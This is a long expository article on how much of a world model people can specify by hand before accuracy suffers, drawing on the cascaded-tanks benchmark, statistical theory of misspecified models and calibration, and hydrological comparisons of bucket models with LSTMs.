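# How much of a world model people can write by hand before accuracy falls

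## What a hand-written world model is

A world model predicts how part of the world will change, including in response to actions. A weather simulation is one, and so is a neural network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after the arm moves. People can write the model's variables and laws by hand, have a computer learn them from data, or mix the two. Writing in a correct law reduces the data the model needs, but a wrong law adds an error that more data cannot remove. Engineers have long had to decide how much of a model they can write by hand before its predictions get worse. The question now matters to AI safety as well, because some researchers propose using a written model of the world to prove that AI systems are safe.

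Definitions of a world model in robotics depend on what the system does, although the term has recently come to suggest a neural network. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a world model if it estimates how relevant parts of the outside world will change and, for a robot, what will happen if the robot pushes or grasps something. An object detector doesn't qualify because it describes only the present, and a policy, which maps situations to actions, qualifies only if it also predicts outcomes. A simulator written entirely by hand can qualify, although the survey covers only learned and mixed systems. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cautions that when a video generator produces a plausible picture of the future, this is no evidence that the model captures what the robot's actions do.

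### Two water tanks, written four ways

A small rig at the University of Uppsala, which many research groups have used as a benchmark, illustrates the range of models from hand-written equations to neural networks. A pump lifts water from a reservoir into an upper tank. The water drains through a small hole into a lower tank, then through another back into the reservoir. The model receives the pump voltage and must predict the lower tank's level, which a sensor reports in volts. No sensor measures the upper tank's level. The benchmark has two records, one for fitting models and one for testing them, each with 1,024 readings taken four seconds apart. When the pump runs hard, the tanks overflow and the sensor reading stays at 10 volts.

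Start with fixed equations. By Bernoulli's principle, water leaves a hole at a speed proportional to the square root of the height of water above it, and no water disappears on the way. From these two facts Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, a guide to fitting models of changing systems, set down the following:

dx₁/dt = −k₁√x₁ + k₄u + w₁

dx₂/dt = k₂√x₁ − k₃√x₂ + w₂

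y = x₂ + e

Here x₁ and x₂ are the upper and lower levels, u is the pump voltage, y is the sensor reading, and w₁, w₂ and e are noise. The four constants describe the hardware. If levels are in metres, for instance, k₁ is the area of the upper hole times √(2g), divided by the cross-section of the upper tank, where g is gravitational acceleration. Someone who measured all four constants separately would have a complete model without fitting anything. Schoukens and Ljung call such a model "snow-white".

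On the real rig, measuring with a ruler is not enough to set the constants, because nobody calibrated the sensors. The usual approach is to keep the equations and fit the constants to the data, as Rogers, Holmes and colleagues did at the University of Sheffield in *On a Grey Box Modelling Framework for Nonlinear System Identification*. Their score is the mean squared error as a percentage of the variance of the measured level, so a model that always predicts the average scores 100 (Worden, Barthorpe and colleagues, 2018, *On evolutionary system identification with applications to nonlinear benchmarks*). After fitting, the equations above scored 5.93 on the test record. Adding two terms for friction and other losses lowered the score to 1.78, which means a typical error of about 13% of the level's standard deviation.

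Schoukens and Ljung point out that this improvement is far larger than losses in such a rig could explain, and that the extra terms were also making up for other faults in the model. A fitted constant can therefore improve the predictions even when it no longer measures the quantity it is named after.

A third way is to admit that the written law is incomplete and to learn the rest:

dx/dt = f_known(x, u) + f_unknown(x, u)

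The first term is the law with its few constants, and the second is something flexible, typically a neural network. The equation alone does not determine how the dynamics are divided between the two terms, so the network could learn all of the dynamics and the law would contribute nothing. In *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) choose, among all the pairs of terms that reproduce the data, the one with the smallest learned term. They prove that exactly one such pair exists if the family of written laws is a Chebyshev set, meaning that any possible dynamics has a single nearest member in the family. The first term is then that nearest member, and the network supplies only the difference.

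They tested it on a simulated pendulum with friction, measuring the logarithm of the squared forecast error, where lower is better. A written law that ignored friction scored −0.14. A neural network with no written law did better, at −2.84. The frictionless law plus a learned remainder reached −7.86, close to the −8.28 of the full equation with its constants fitted. Adding the remainder also cut the error in the pendulum's estimated period from 13.2% to 4.0%, because the fit no longer had to distort the period to make up for the missing friction. The data were simulated and the law had a single known omission, which is about the easiest test such a method could have.

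On the real tanks, the simple sum worked less well. Rogers and colleagues first trained a learned model on the written model's errors, but they suspect the written law was already so accurate that these errors were mostly noise. They then gave the learned model the written model's outputs as extra inputs, including its estimate of the unseen upper level, and this did much better, with a test error of 0.82. A written model may also lack a variable, which no correction to its existing laws can supply. In *Model Augmentation for thermo-mechanical hysteretic dynamics* (2026), the written equations are correct as long as a set of pillars sticks in place, but they have no variable to record past slipping. The paper keeps the equations fixed and adds learned hidden states to carry that history.

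Finally, the modeler can drop the written law and learn the whole right-hand side of dx/dt = f_unknown(x, u). In *Continuous-time system identification with neural networks* (2020), Forgione and Piga trained such a network on the tanks. Its typical error was 0.08 volts on the training record but 0.33 volts on the test record, part of which contains a condition that never occurs in training. They note that only one published result was better, 0.18 volts, from a model that explicitly described the overflow.

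The Sheffield group also tested a purely learned model, a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical curve-fitter) that predicts each reading from recent voltages and readings. Its error on their percentage score was 4.62, better than the simple law but worse than the law with two more terms. The error was only 0.06 when the group supplied the true previous readings at every step. In *Black- and white-box approaches for cascaded tanks benchmark system identification*, Giordano and Sjöberg also found that simple learned models predict the next reading well, but that predicting a long run without corrections requires a fairly precise description of the nonlinear effects. The long run usually matters more for a world model, since a planner has to look many steps ahead without seeing the results.

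Later results keep the same order but narrow the margin. *Non-intrusive nonlinear reduced-order modeling with variable projection* (2026) still ranks the written overflow model first at 0.18 volts, followed by a network built around physical equations at 0.221 and the best purely learned methods at about 0.30. Some networks exceed 1.2. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Output Error Noise Models* (2025) lists a purely learned method at 0.22 against 0.19 for the written model, but notes that different groups divided the data differently. In *ASIA* (2026), an AI agent searching for a good model of the tanks tried physical equations among its later candidates, found no improvement, and kept a neural network. The advantage of physics on this rig seems to depend on people describing the overflow well, and one short record from one rig cannot show how general it is.

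### What a person may specify

Someone who writes a world model makes at least six kinds of choice, any of which can instead be learned partly or wholly from data.

| Part of the model | Written in full, for the tanks | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Two water levels and a pump voltage | Hidden states with no fixed meaning |
| Links | The pump feeds the upper tank, which feeds the lower | Any variable may affect any other |
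| Form of each law | Outflow grows with the square root of the level | A neural network replaces the square root |
| Parameter values | k₁ comes from the size of the hole and the tank | Fitting sets k₁, freely or within a range |
| Noise | A stated size and distribution for each disturbance | The data determine it |
| Limits of validity | The equations hold until a tank overflows | The model returns a number for any input |

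Schoukens and Ljung arrange models on a single scale of shades, from snow-white to "pit-black", where a prediction comes straight from neighbouring data points. The scale is a useful summary, but the rows of the table can vary independently. *Data-driven and Physics Informed Modelling of Chinese Hamster Ovary Cell Bioreactors* (2023) compares models with unknown constants to models with unknown expressions, and allows a mixture of the two. A single row can also vary by degree. One model in *Green Physics-Informed Machine Learning Models For Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) fixes the period of a repeating pattern at its true value, while another only confines it to within 10%. The port-Hamiltonian network for the tanks has a written rule for how energy is exchanged and lost but learns the functions inside it, and the rule is enough to guarantee that the network's predictions stay stable.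 Rogers and colleagues deliberately left noise out of their written model so that the learned part would have all the unexplained behaviour to work with.

The amount people write by hand also doesn't indicate how much it will matter. Schoukens and Ljung describe a buffer vessel in a Swedish pulp mill, where engineers wanted to predict a property of the outgoing pulp from the same property of the incoming pulp. A linear model reproduced 21.1% of the variation in the output. The flow and level in the vessel kept changing, so a lot of pulp or very little could move through it in an hour. When the modellers measured time by flow relative to level, the same kind of linear model reproduced 60.4%, even though they had written no law for how the pulp behaves.

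Models at the other end of the scale also depend on human choices. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that even a learned scientific predictor generally starts from a problem that people defined, with inputs and outputs in a fixed form, training data that people selected and a measure of success from outside. "Fully learned" normally means that people made these choices but did not write the laws by hand.

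### The main families

A simulator computes the future step by step from laws that programmers wrote. For example, a traditional weather model uses equations for the motion of air. The constants in those laws may still come from data.

A probabilistic program defines a probability model using code that makes random choices. A program for the tanks might draw the size of a hole and the disturbances at random and then run the equations. Given real readings, an inference algorithm finds the hole sizes that would make them likely.

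A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or programs. Samadi and Schuppert (2026) write in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the logical side determines which possibilities are admissible, and the learned side determines how plausible each of those is. For the tanks, a rule could exclude negative water levels, and a network could estimate how plausible each remaining level is.

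Hybrid models, which engineers also call grey-box models, combine parts that people wrote with parts learned from data. Samadi and Schuppert's standard example is a model of a bioreactor in which the mass balances are fixed equations and the cells' growth rate is learned. The learned part can also replace a single term inside an equation, as in the "universal differential equations" that *Scalable Artificial Intelligence for Science* (2024) describes.

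Learned models are usually neural networks fitted to data, with few explicit laws. Some predict images directly, while others predict a compressed internal state that a planner can use but a person may not be able to read.

### Three standards

A model can be accurate in familiar conditions, accurate out of distribution (in conditions unlike those in its data), or sound, and it can meet any one of these standards while failing another. Forgione and Piga's network did very well on its training record and about four times worse on a record with something new in it. New conditions can also be hard to recognise from the inputs. Schoukens and Ljung fitted a model of an oscillator with a nonlinear spring to one type of signal, then tested it on another with almost the same maximum strength and mix of frequencies. The second signal drove the oscillator into states that the first never reached, where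 the model's errors were much larger.

A model is sound if it never excludes what really happens. Soundness applies most naturally to a model that predicts a set of outcomes. If S(t) is the set the model allows at time t and y(t) is what occurs, the model is sound when y(t) is in S(t) at every t. For a working sensor, "the lower tank will read between 0 and 10" is a sound prediction, but it doesn't help anyone choose a pump voltage. The fitted law, with its error of 1.78, is far more useful but isn't sound, because the true reading nearly always differs from the single number it gives. Adding error bars does not necessarily make it sound. Schoukens and Ljung warn that when the form of a model is wrong, the calculated uncertainty understates how much the results actually vary.

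When the upper tank overflows, some of the water falls into the lower tank and the rest goes straight to the reservoir, in proportions that vary partly at random. A modeller who doesn't know the proportions can allow every share from none to all. This is called nondeterminism, which means listing the possible behaviours without giving them probabilities. If the rest of the model is right, the result is a sound overapproximation, a set of predictions that always includes the true one along with many others. These predictions will be vague about the water level during a spill. A modeller who forgot that tanks can spill would get more precise predictions, but some of them would rule out what actually happened.

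Supporters of written structure expect a correct law to need little data to fit and to keep holding where nobody has taken measurements. In *Green Physics-Informed Machine Learning Models For Structural Health Monitoring*, for example, a model of an artificial surface with a built-in repeating pattern did far better outside its training data than one without. Sceptics expect written structure to limit accuracy, because a law with the wrong form stays wrong however much data is added, as the frictionless pendulum did, while a flexible model can keep improving. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued from the history of AI that general methods with more computing power tend to do better in the end.

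## What statistical theory says about fixed structure

Statistical theory explains in general terms why the frictionless pendulum did badly and why a good law for the tanks did well. The simplest version of the explanation needs a little algebra and one fact about least squares, the method of choosing parameter values to minimize the sum of squared errors.

Suppose someone takes n readings, each with independent noise of variance σ², and fits a hand-written model with k adjustable parameters. The model's predictions will differ from the true values for two reasons. If the law has the wrong form, even the best parameter values leave a gap. This is the structural error, and b² stands for its average square. The fit also follows some of the noise, which produces estimation error. The noise in n readings has a total squared size of about nσ², spread evenly over the n independent directions in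 which the readings can vary. A model with k parameters can move in k of those directions, so it picks up kσ² of the noise, or σ²k/n per reading. The two errors are at right angles to each other, so their squares add:

error of the hand-written model = b² + σ²k/n

Now take a flexible model with many more parameters, K, which can represent the truth exactly. It has no structural error:

error of the flexible model = σ²K/n

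The flexible model wins when σ²K/n is less than b² + σ²k/n, which happens once

n > σ²(K − k)/b²

With k = 5, K = 500, σ² = 1 and b² = 0.05, the crossover is at 495/0.05 = 9,900 readings. The table also includes a hybrid model with 55 total parameters and a remaining structural error of 0.01.

| Readings | Hand-written | Hybrid | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.5 |
| 9,900 | 0.0505 | 0.0156 | 0.0505 |
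| 100,000 | 0.05005 | 0.01055 | 0.005 |

On these figures, the hand-written model alone is best up to 1,250 readings, the hybrid from there to 44,500, and the flexible model after that. A hundred times more data barely helps the hand-written model, because nearly all of its error comes from its structure. The right amount of hand-written structure therefore depends on how much data there is. Modelers can also vary that amount gradually, as some economists do by putting an adjustable weight on theory.

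Halving b quadruples the crossover to 39,600 readings, and if the law is exactly right, the flexible model never matches its accuracy. Doubling the noise variance doubles the crossover, so written laws help most where data are scarce and noisy.

### What the formula leaves out

The derivation assumes independent readings, a flexible model that can represent the true system, and new cases that resemble the old ones. Successive readings from the water tanks are not independent, so 1,024 of them carry less information than 1,024 independent readings would. The formula also applies only to single predictions, not to the long runs that a planner needs.

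The formula also fails for modern neural networks, for a different reason: they often have more parameters than there are readings. Infinitely many parameter settings then fit the data exactly, and the error on new cases depends on which of them the training method finds. In experiments, the error often rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of readings and then falls again beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much data a network needs, and putting K = 1,000,000 into the formula would greatly overstate the network's error. The trade-off remains, since a network trained on too little data still makes errors, but there is no simple value of K to use.

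Changes in conditions matter more for the argument about written structure. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied the case where the inputs change but the law connecting inputs to outputs stays the same. They proved that if the model has the correct form, an ordinary fit to the old data is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Its error is at most proportional, apart from a logarithmic factor, to

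Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n

where I_S and I_T (the Fisher information) measure how much one reading from the old and the new conditions reveals about the parameters. When the conditions are the same, the trace Tr is just the number of parameters, and the k/n of the simple formula returns. For a straight line through the origin, it is the average of x² in the new conditions divided by the average in the old. If the readings lie evenly between x = 0 and x = 4 and the model must predict at x = 6, the ratio is 36/5.33, or 6.75. The modeller needs 6.75 times as much data for the same accuracy, but the error still shrinks towards zero in a place where nobody has measured anything.

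None of this holds if the form is wrong. Ge and colleagues show that an ordinary fit is then no longer the best choice, and that in certain worst cases the best method gives more weight to old readings that resemble the new conditions. The old data must include some such readings for this to work. They study the case where the form is right because, they suggest, very large models can represent almost anything and so are "approximately" correct in form. Their theorems do not establish this for any particular network.

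### Bayesian inference when every candidate is wrong

Bayesian inference gives each candidate model a probability and updates it as data arrive, but these probabilities only compare the candidates with one another, so they don't guard against leaving out the true model. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, but a modeller considers only two possibilities, a 60% chance of heads and a 30% chance, and starts with even odds between them. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 60% are (0.6 × 0.4)⁵⁰ to (0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰, or about 790 to 1. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, they are about 10²⁹ to 1, so the extra data has made the modeller practically certain of a false claim.

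The general result has the same character. In a review of the problem, Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, give the value θ* on which the posterior (the updated distribution over parameters) normally settles:

θ* = the θ that minimises ∫ p*(y) log[p*(y)/p(y|θ)] dy

Here p* is the true distribution of the data and p(y|θ) is the model's. The integral, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much lower the model's log-probability for the data is, on average, than the true distribution's. When no value of θ gives the true distribution, the posterior concentrates on the value with the smallest divergence.

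The width of the posterior can be wrong too. For a single parameter, let V be the variance of the log-likelihood's slope at θ*, and D the log-likelihood's average curvature there. When the model is correct, V equals D, and the posterior variance of 1/D matches the estimate's variance across data sets (Bochkina, 2022, *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*). When the model is wrong, the estimate's variance is V/D², but the posterior variance is still 1/D, so the intervals can be too narrow or too wide (*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, 2023). Statisticians can correct the width. Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, developed a method with guaranteed coverage of the closest-fitting value even when the simulator is wrong. But as with the fitted constants of the tanks, that value need not be the physical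 one.

A model can fit the data well even when its fixed structure is wrong. Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, simulated cells growing in a dish until crowding stopped them. Growth slowed with the square of the density, but they fitted the standard logistic law, in which it slows in direct proportion to density. The fit was excellent and each estimate of the growth rate was precise. But the estimates changed with the starting number of cells, so a biologist comparing two dishes that started with different numbers would have concluded that identical cells had different growth rates. Replacing the fixed crowding law with a flexible curve made the estimates less precise but more accurate.

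Sometimes the posterior doesn't even settle on the closest model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, built a case where the right answer was a flat line and the candidates included it. The candidates were wrong only about the noise, which they assumed was the same everywhere. In fact, about half the readings lay exactly on the line and the rest scattered around it. As data accumulated, the posterior moved to ever more complicated curves and predicted badly. Giving the data less weight in each update fixed this. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often this happens with real data, but their case shows that a modeller who has the law right can still get bad predictions by misdescribing the noise.

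The result of fitting a simulator can also depend on the inference method. Many simulators are too complicated for anyone to calculate the probability of the data, so statisticians run them many times and compare the output with the observed data. Kelly and colleagues fitted a one-parameter simulator to data from a quite different process. The sensible parameter value was zero, because neighbouring readings in the data were uncorrelated. A method that keeps the parameter values whose simulated data look most like the observed data gave estimates around zero. A method that assumes a bell-shaped distribution for the summary statistics gave a distribution for the parameter with several peaks away from zero. Of two neural methods, one did well and the other gave estimates at the edge of the allowed range.

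Neural methods are especially vulnerable to a wrong simulator because the network learns only from simulated data. The real observations can lie outside its training data, so it has to extrapolate. Kelly and Frazier (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, improved accuracy in two synthetic examples and one real one by concentrating training near the observed data and using a network that tolerates mismatch. The usual checks don't catch the failure because they also use simulated data. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), which has a language model write candidate simulators, found its inference network approximately calibrated in 200 simulated tests, but cautions that these tests don't certify the results if a candidate simulator is wrong.

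### A term for the model's own error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed putting the model's error into the equation. Leaving out a scaling factor that they also allowed, it is

y = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where η is the simulator with parameters θ, ε is measurement noise, and δ is a discrepancy term, an unknown function for the gap between the simulator and reality. They gave δ a Gaussian process prior, which favours smooth curves, and inferred θ and δ together. One of their illustrations used data from a nuclear release at Tomsk.

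Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, tested the idea on an imaginary "simple machine", for which the right answer is known. Someone puts in effort x and gets out work y. The hand-written law is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and its true value is 0.65. In reality friction takes a growing share, and the output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). For small x the two almost coincide. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of β, with their standard deviations, for a modeller who ignores the discrepancy:

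| Readings | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the lower range, the true value lies about three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 readings and more than six with 91. The estimates from the two ranges also differ, though they should describe the same property of the same machine. An engineer with both sets of data could take this disagreement as a warning, but an engineer with only one set would see a stable estimate and a shrinking error bar.

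Adding a vague discrepancy term makes the posterior for β much wider and stops it from getting worse with more data. The posterior still misses the true value because β and δ are not identifiable, meaning that different pairs of them predict exactly the same observations. For example, the machine's output at x = 2 is 1.182. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.118 gives that output, and so does an efficiency of 0.5 with a discrepancy of +0.182. The same is true at every x, because any β fits if δ(x) equals the real output minus βx. Even unlimited data would therefore determine only the sum βx + δ(x), not β and δ(x) separately.

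*A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) points out that even with unlimited data, the modeller's prior beliefs about δ can keep influencing the estimate of θ. The review adds that many still consider the framework a gold standard for prediction between existing data points, where only the sum of the model's output and δ matters. In O'Hagan's example, the prediction at x = 1.5 improves steadily as readings accumulate.

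The problem is therefore serious for estimating true physical parameters, but much less so for making predictions in familiar conditions. Yin and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with the pendulum and chose the smallest learned term. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses a similar rule, which prevents the discrepancy from reproducing the effect of a change in the parameters. Such rules give a unique answer, but it need not be the physical one. On the simple machine, the second rule requires xδ(x) to average to zero over the data, which again gives the least-squares slope of about 0.57.

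To recover 0.65, the modeller has to know something about the friction. O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at x = 0, and to be falling at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. These conditions bring the estimate much closer to 0.65. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) argues that such detailed knowledge about the slope of an unknown function is hard to obtain, and instead fixes the discrepancy's average over a chosen range. The estimate then depends a good deal on the range. On the simple machine, setting the average to zero between 0.2 and 4 gives an efficiency of 0.574, while setting it to zero between 0.2 and 0.5, where friction has little effect, gives 0.638. A person still has to supply the missing knowledge, though in a form that may be easier to get right.

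### Predicting outside the data

A correct law helps outside the data because the same few constants apply everywhere, so readings in one place determine what happens in another. For the same reason, a wrong law also produces errors outside the data. Suppose a modeller fits the simple machine's line to data from x = 0.1 to 4 and gets a slope of 0.565. At x = 1.5 the line predicts 0.85, and the machine's actual output is 0.91. At x = 6 the line predicts 3.39 but the output is 3.00, and at x = 20 it predicts 11.3 but the output is 6.5. Within the data, least squares balances the errors, leaving the line slightly too low in the middle and slightly too high at the end. Beyond the data, no readings keep the line near the curve, and the gap keeps growing.

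Using the true efficiency, β = 0.65, makes these predictions worse. The line then predicts 3.9 at x = 6, which is more than twice as far off as before, because the fitted slope had partly made up for the missing friction. To predict far outside the data, a modeller needs both the right constants and the right discrepancy in that region.

The model in O'Hagan's second example performs worse. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, but the written law has the wrong form of cooling. After fitting to 91 readings from the first unit of time, the model predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0. The real peak was 12.2 at time 2.24. Fitting to readings that continued past the peak lowered the predicted peak to 11.9 but raised the estimated initial heating rate from 10.6 to 12.8. The true rate was 10.

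A vague discrepancy term doesn't correct the forecast far from the data. There, a Gaussian process with a mean of zero returns to zero, so the prediction becomes the uncorrected simulator with a wide error bar, which O'Hagan warns may still be too narrow. Dropping the law isn't safe either, because a purely learned Gaussian process returns to whatever mean its designer gave it, which at x = 20 is no better founded than the straight line. Every model relies on assumptions outside the data, and a written law at least makes them visible, so people can question them.

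Some recent evidence suggests that people can supply enough of the missing knowledge. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, split the discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter values and parts that come from using the wrong ones, and fixed the average of the first part over chosen regions. They applied this to mirrors for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, and predicted the mirrors' behaviour at temperatures far above those in the data. The predictions were much better than those of existing calibration methods. When nothing better is known, the method sets the averages to zero by default, which is a guess about physics that happened to work well in this system.

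A modeller who can't describe the friction can still make a weaker claim. Friction never adds work, so the output of the simple machine always lies between 0 and 0.65x. This range is a sound overapproximation at any distance from the data, and at x = 20 it runs from 0 to 13. The claim holds only if the assumed efficiency is not too low. If the upper limit were 0.565x, using the fitted efficiency, the claim would be false for every x below about 3, where most of the data lie.

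### The missing number

To use the crossover formula, an engineer needs a value for b, which no theorem supplies for a river, a market or a hospital and which is hard to estimate from data. In the earlier example, σ² = 1 and b² = 0.05. Even if the engineer knows the noise variance exactly and tests the written model on 1,000 new readings, chance alone moves the average squared error by about √(2/1,000), or 0.045, so the 0.05 added by the structural error is barely detectable. An engineer who already suspected the shape of the error could add a term for it and detect it easily, but nobody has that suspicion when they don't know the law is wrong.

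Engineers can estimate part of the discrepancy by experimenting on the simulator, for instance by changing an approximation and measuring how much the output changes. These experiments can't reveal a process that nobody thought to include. mogp-emulator's *Discussion: Why Model Discrepancy?*, part of the documentation for a calibration toolkit, describes assessing the discrepancy as difficult and subtle. It describes the discrepancy term as a simple stand-in for an extremely complex difference that has no single true value.

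The value of b for a given law also depends on the conditions. For the simple machine, b is tiny below x = 1 and large at x = 20, so a value measured in one set of conditions may be useless in another. Because b is an average, a model with a small average error can still be badly wrong in rare cases, which is enough to make it unsound. Modellers therefore have to measure b in each domain, by giving a written model and a flexible one the same growing body of data and seeing where the written model's error stops falling.

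## River-flow models with physical structure added and removed

Hydrologists have come closer than most scientists to measuring the structural error of their models. Their standard task is to predict how much water passes a river gauge each day. The model receives daily rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation (how much water the air could take up if the ground were always wet) for the catchment, which is the land that drains to the gauge. It also receives fixed properties of the catchment, such as its area, soil and plant cover. Because the model uses observed weather, errors in weather forecasts don't affect the test.

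Public datasets cover 671 catchments in Britain, 671 in the United States and 561 in Australia. Researchers can give a written model and a learned one the same inputs, fit both to the same years and test both on later years. They can also add or remove a single law and repeat the test. With hundreds of rivers, the result depends much less on any one record than it did for the water tanks. If the learned model does better, the inputs must have contained information that the written model did not use.

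### Buckets, networks and a score

The traditional written model treats a catchment as one or more leaking buckets. For a single bucket holding an amount of water S,

dS/dt = P − E − Q, with Q = S/k

where P is rainfall, E is evaporation, Q is the flow into the river and k is a time in days. If k is 10 and the bucket holds 100 mm of water (spread evenly over the catchment), about 10 mm leaves on the first day. Practical models connect several buckets. The Simple Hydrological Model, or SHM, has five, for snow, soil, and fast, medium and slow flow, and eight adjustable parameters. Its soil passes on a fraction (S/S_max)^β of the water that enters it. With β = 2, half-full soil passes on a quarter of the water and soil that is 90% full passes on 81%.

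The usual learned model is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It is a recurrent neural network, which means that it reads the weather one day at a time and carries a set of numbers forward from each day to the next. Each of its memory cells follows the rule

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

where fₜ is the fraction of the old value that the cell keeps and iₜgₜ is what it adds. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, point out how similar this is to a bucket, which keeps a fraction of its water each day and adds the new rain. But a bucket's fraction is usually constant, while the network recalculates fₜ daily from the weather and its own previous state. The cell's contents also need not be an amount of water, so nothing stops the network from predicting more flow than the rain could supply.

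Hydrologists usually score both kinds of model by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed flow − predicted flow)² / Σ(observed flow − average observed flow)²

A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0, and there is no lower limit. NSE equals 1 minus the Sheffield group's percentage, written as a fraction, so the simple tank equations would have an NSE of 0.94. Because the errors are squared, a few floods can affect the score more than months of low water. Studies normally report the median catchment's score.

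### How the networks overtook the written models

LSTMs overtook the hand-built models over a few years from 2018. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) traces the change to a series of papers by Frederik Kratzert and colleagues, who trained one network on hundreds of American catchments at once, and to a British comparison in 2021. Also in 2021, Grey Nearing and colleagues concluded that the large datasets contained more information about catchments than hydrological theory had used.

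In the British tests by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, SHM, the written model, predicted flow much less accurately than an LSTM. SHM had a median NSE of 0.76 and the LSTM had 0.87, even though the researchers fitted SHM to each catchment separately and kept the better result of two search methods. In the median catchment, SHM left 24% of the variation in flow unexplained, compared with 13% for the LSTM.

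A bucket model generally does best when fitted to one river at a time, whereas an LSTM does best when trained on all the rivers together. Pooling the rivers' data gives the LSTM far more readings than any one river could, and with that many readings the crossover formula favours a flexible model.

### Does conserving water make predictions worse?

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that enforcing conservation of mass might make the hand-written models less accurate. Rain gauges miss some rain, and groundwater can cross a catchment's boundary unmeasured. A model that must conserve water carries these input errors into its predicted river flow, while a neural network can learn to correct them.

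Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested this on 530 American catchments. They compared an ordinary LSTM with a version that Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021) had introduced in *MC-LSTM*, in which the cells hold water and the gates only move it around. Some cells collect water that never reaches the gauge, for instance because it evaporates. The network can therefore lose any amount of water but can't create it. The third model was Sacramento, a traditional bucket model. Frame and colleagues ran all three on two rainfall datasets that disagree about how much rain fell, and obtained these median scores:

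| Rainfall data | LSTM | Water-conserving LSTM | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Conserving water lowered the network's score by at most 0.01, while Sacramento was 0.07 to 0.12 behind. Most of the gap must therefore come from the other parts of the hand-written model, such as the number of buckets, their connections and the outflow laws, or from how people fitted it. The effect of conservation looks larger when measured by mutual information, which Frame and colleagues also report and which is how much a prediction reduces uncertainty about the actual flow. With Daymet rainfall, the LSTM scored 0.40, the water-conserving version 0.37 and Sacramento 0.33, so conservation accounts for about two-fifths of the gap on this measure.

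The choice of rainfall data also affected accuracy. Daymet probably overstates rainfall in the eastern United States, and Sacramento predicted too much flow there. Both networks still did better with Daymet than with NLDAS. They could learn to correct the bias and use whatever else Daymet recorded more accurately. The water-conserving network could do this by sending the surplus water to its loss cells, so requiring it to conserve water did little harm.

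### A network that sets a bucket model's parameters

Dapeng Feng and colleagues tried a closer combination in 2022. They kept the equations of HBV, a widely used bucket model, and used an LSTM to set the parameters, some of which changed daily. On the American catchments, the hybrid came within 0.02 of a pure LSTM. It should also be easier to interpret, because it still had snow, soil and groundwater stores that people could inspect.

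Xia gives reasons to doubt that HBV's equations account for much of the hybrid's accuracy. The hybrid averaged sixteen parallel copies of HBV, and most of the gain came from this mixture. Letting parameters change daily added only 0.018. In a later test by other researchers, sixteen copies with constant parameters scored 0.71, against 0.63 for one copy.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues asked whether the written part needed to be right at all. They connected an LSTM to SHM and let it set all eight parameters every day. Then they replaced SHM with a single bucket, and after that with a structure they called "NonSense", which sends rain first into the slow groundwater store, then up through the medium-speed store and finally into the soil, from which it flows into the river. These are the median scores in Britain:

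| Written part | Constant parameters | Network sets parameters daily |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None (pure LSTM) | not applicable | 0.87 |

The hybrid with the absurd structure beat the properly written model in 60% of catchments. The single bucket shows how this is possible. The network could set k anywhere from 1 to 500 days, so with 100 mm in the bucket, it could choose any daily outflow from 0.2 to 100 mm. With k that free, the equation rules out very little. When a learned part can compensate for a wrong written part, the accuracy of the whole model is almost no evidence that the written part is correct.

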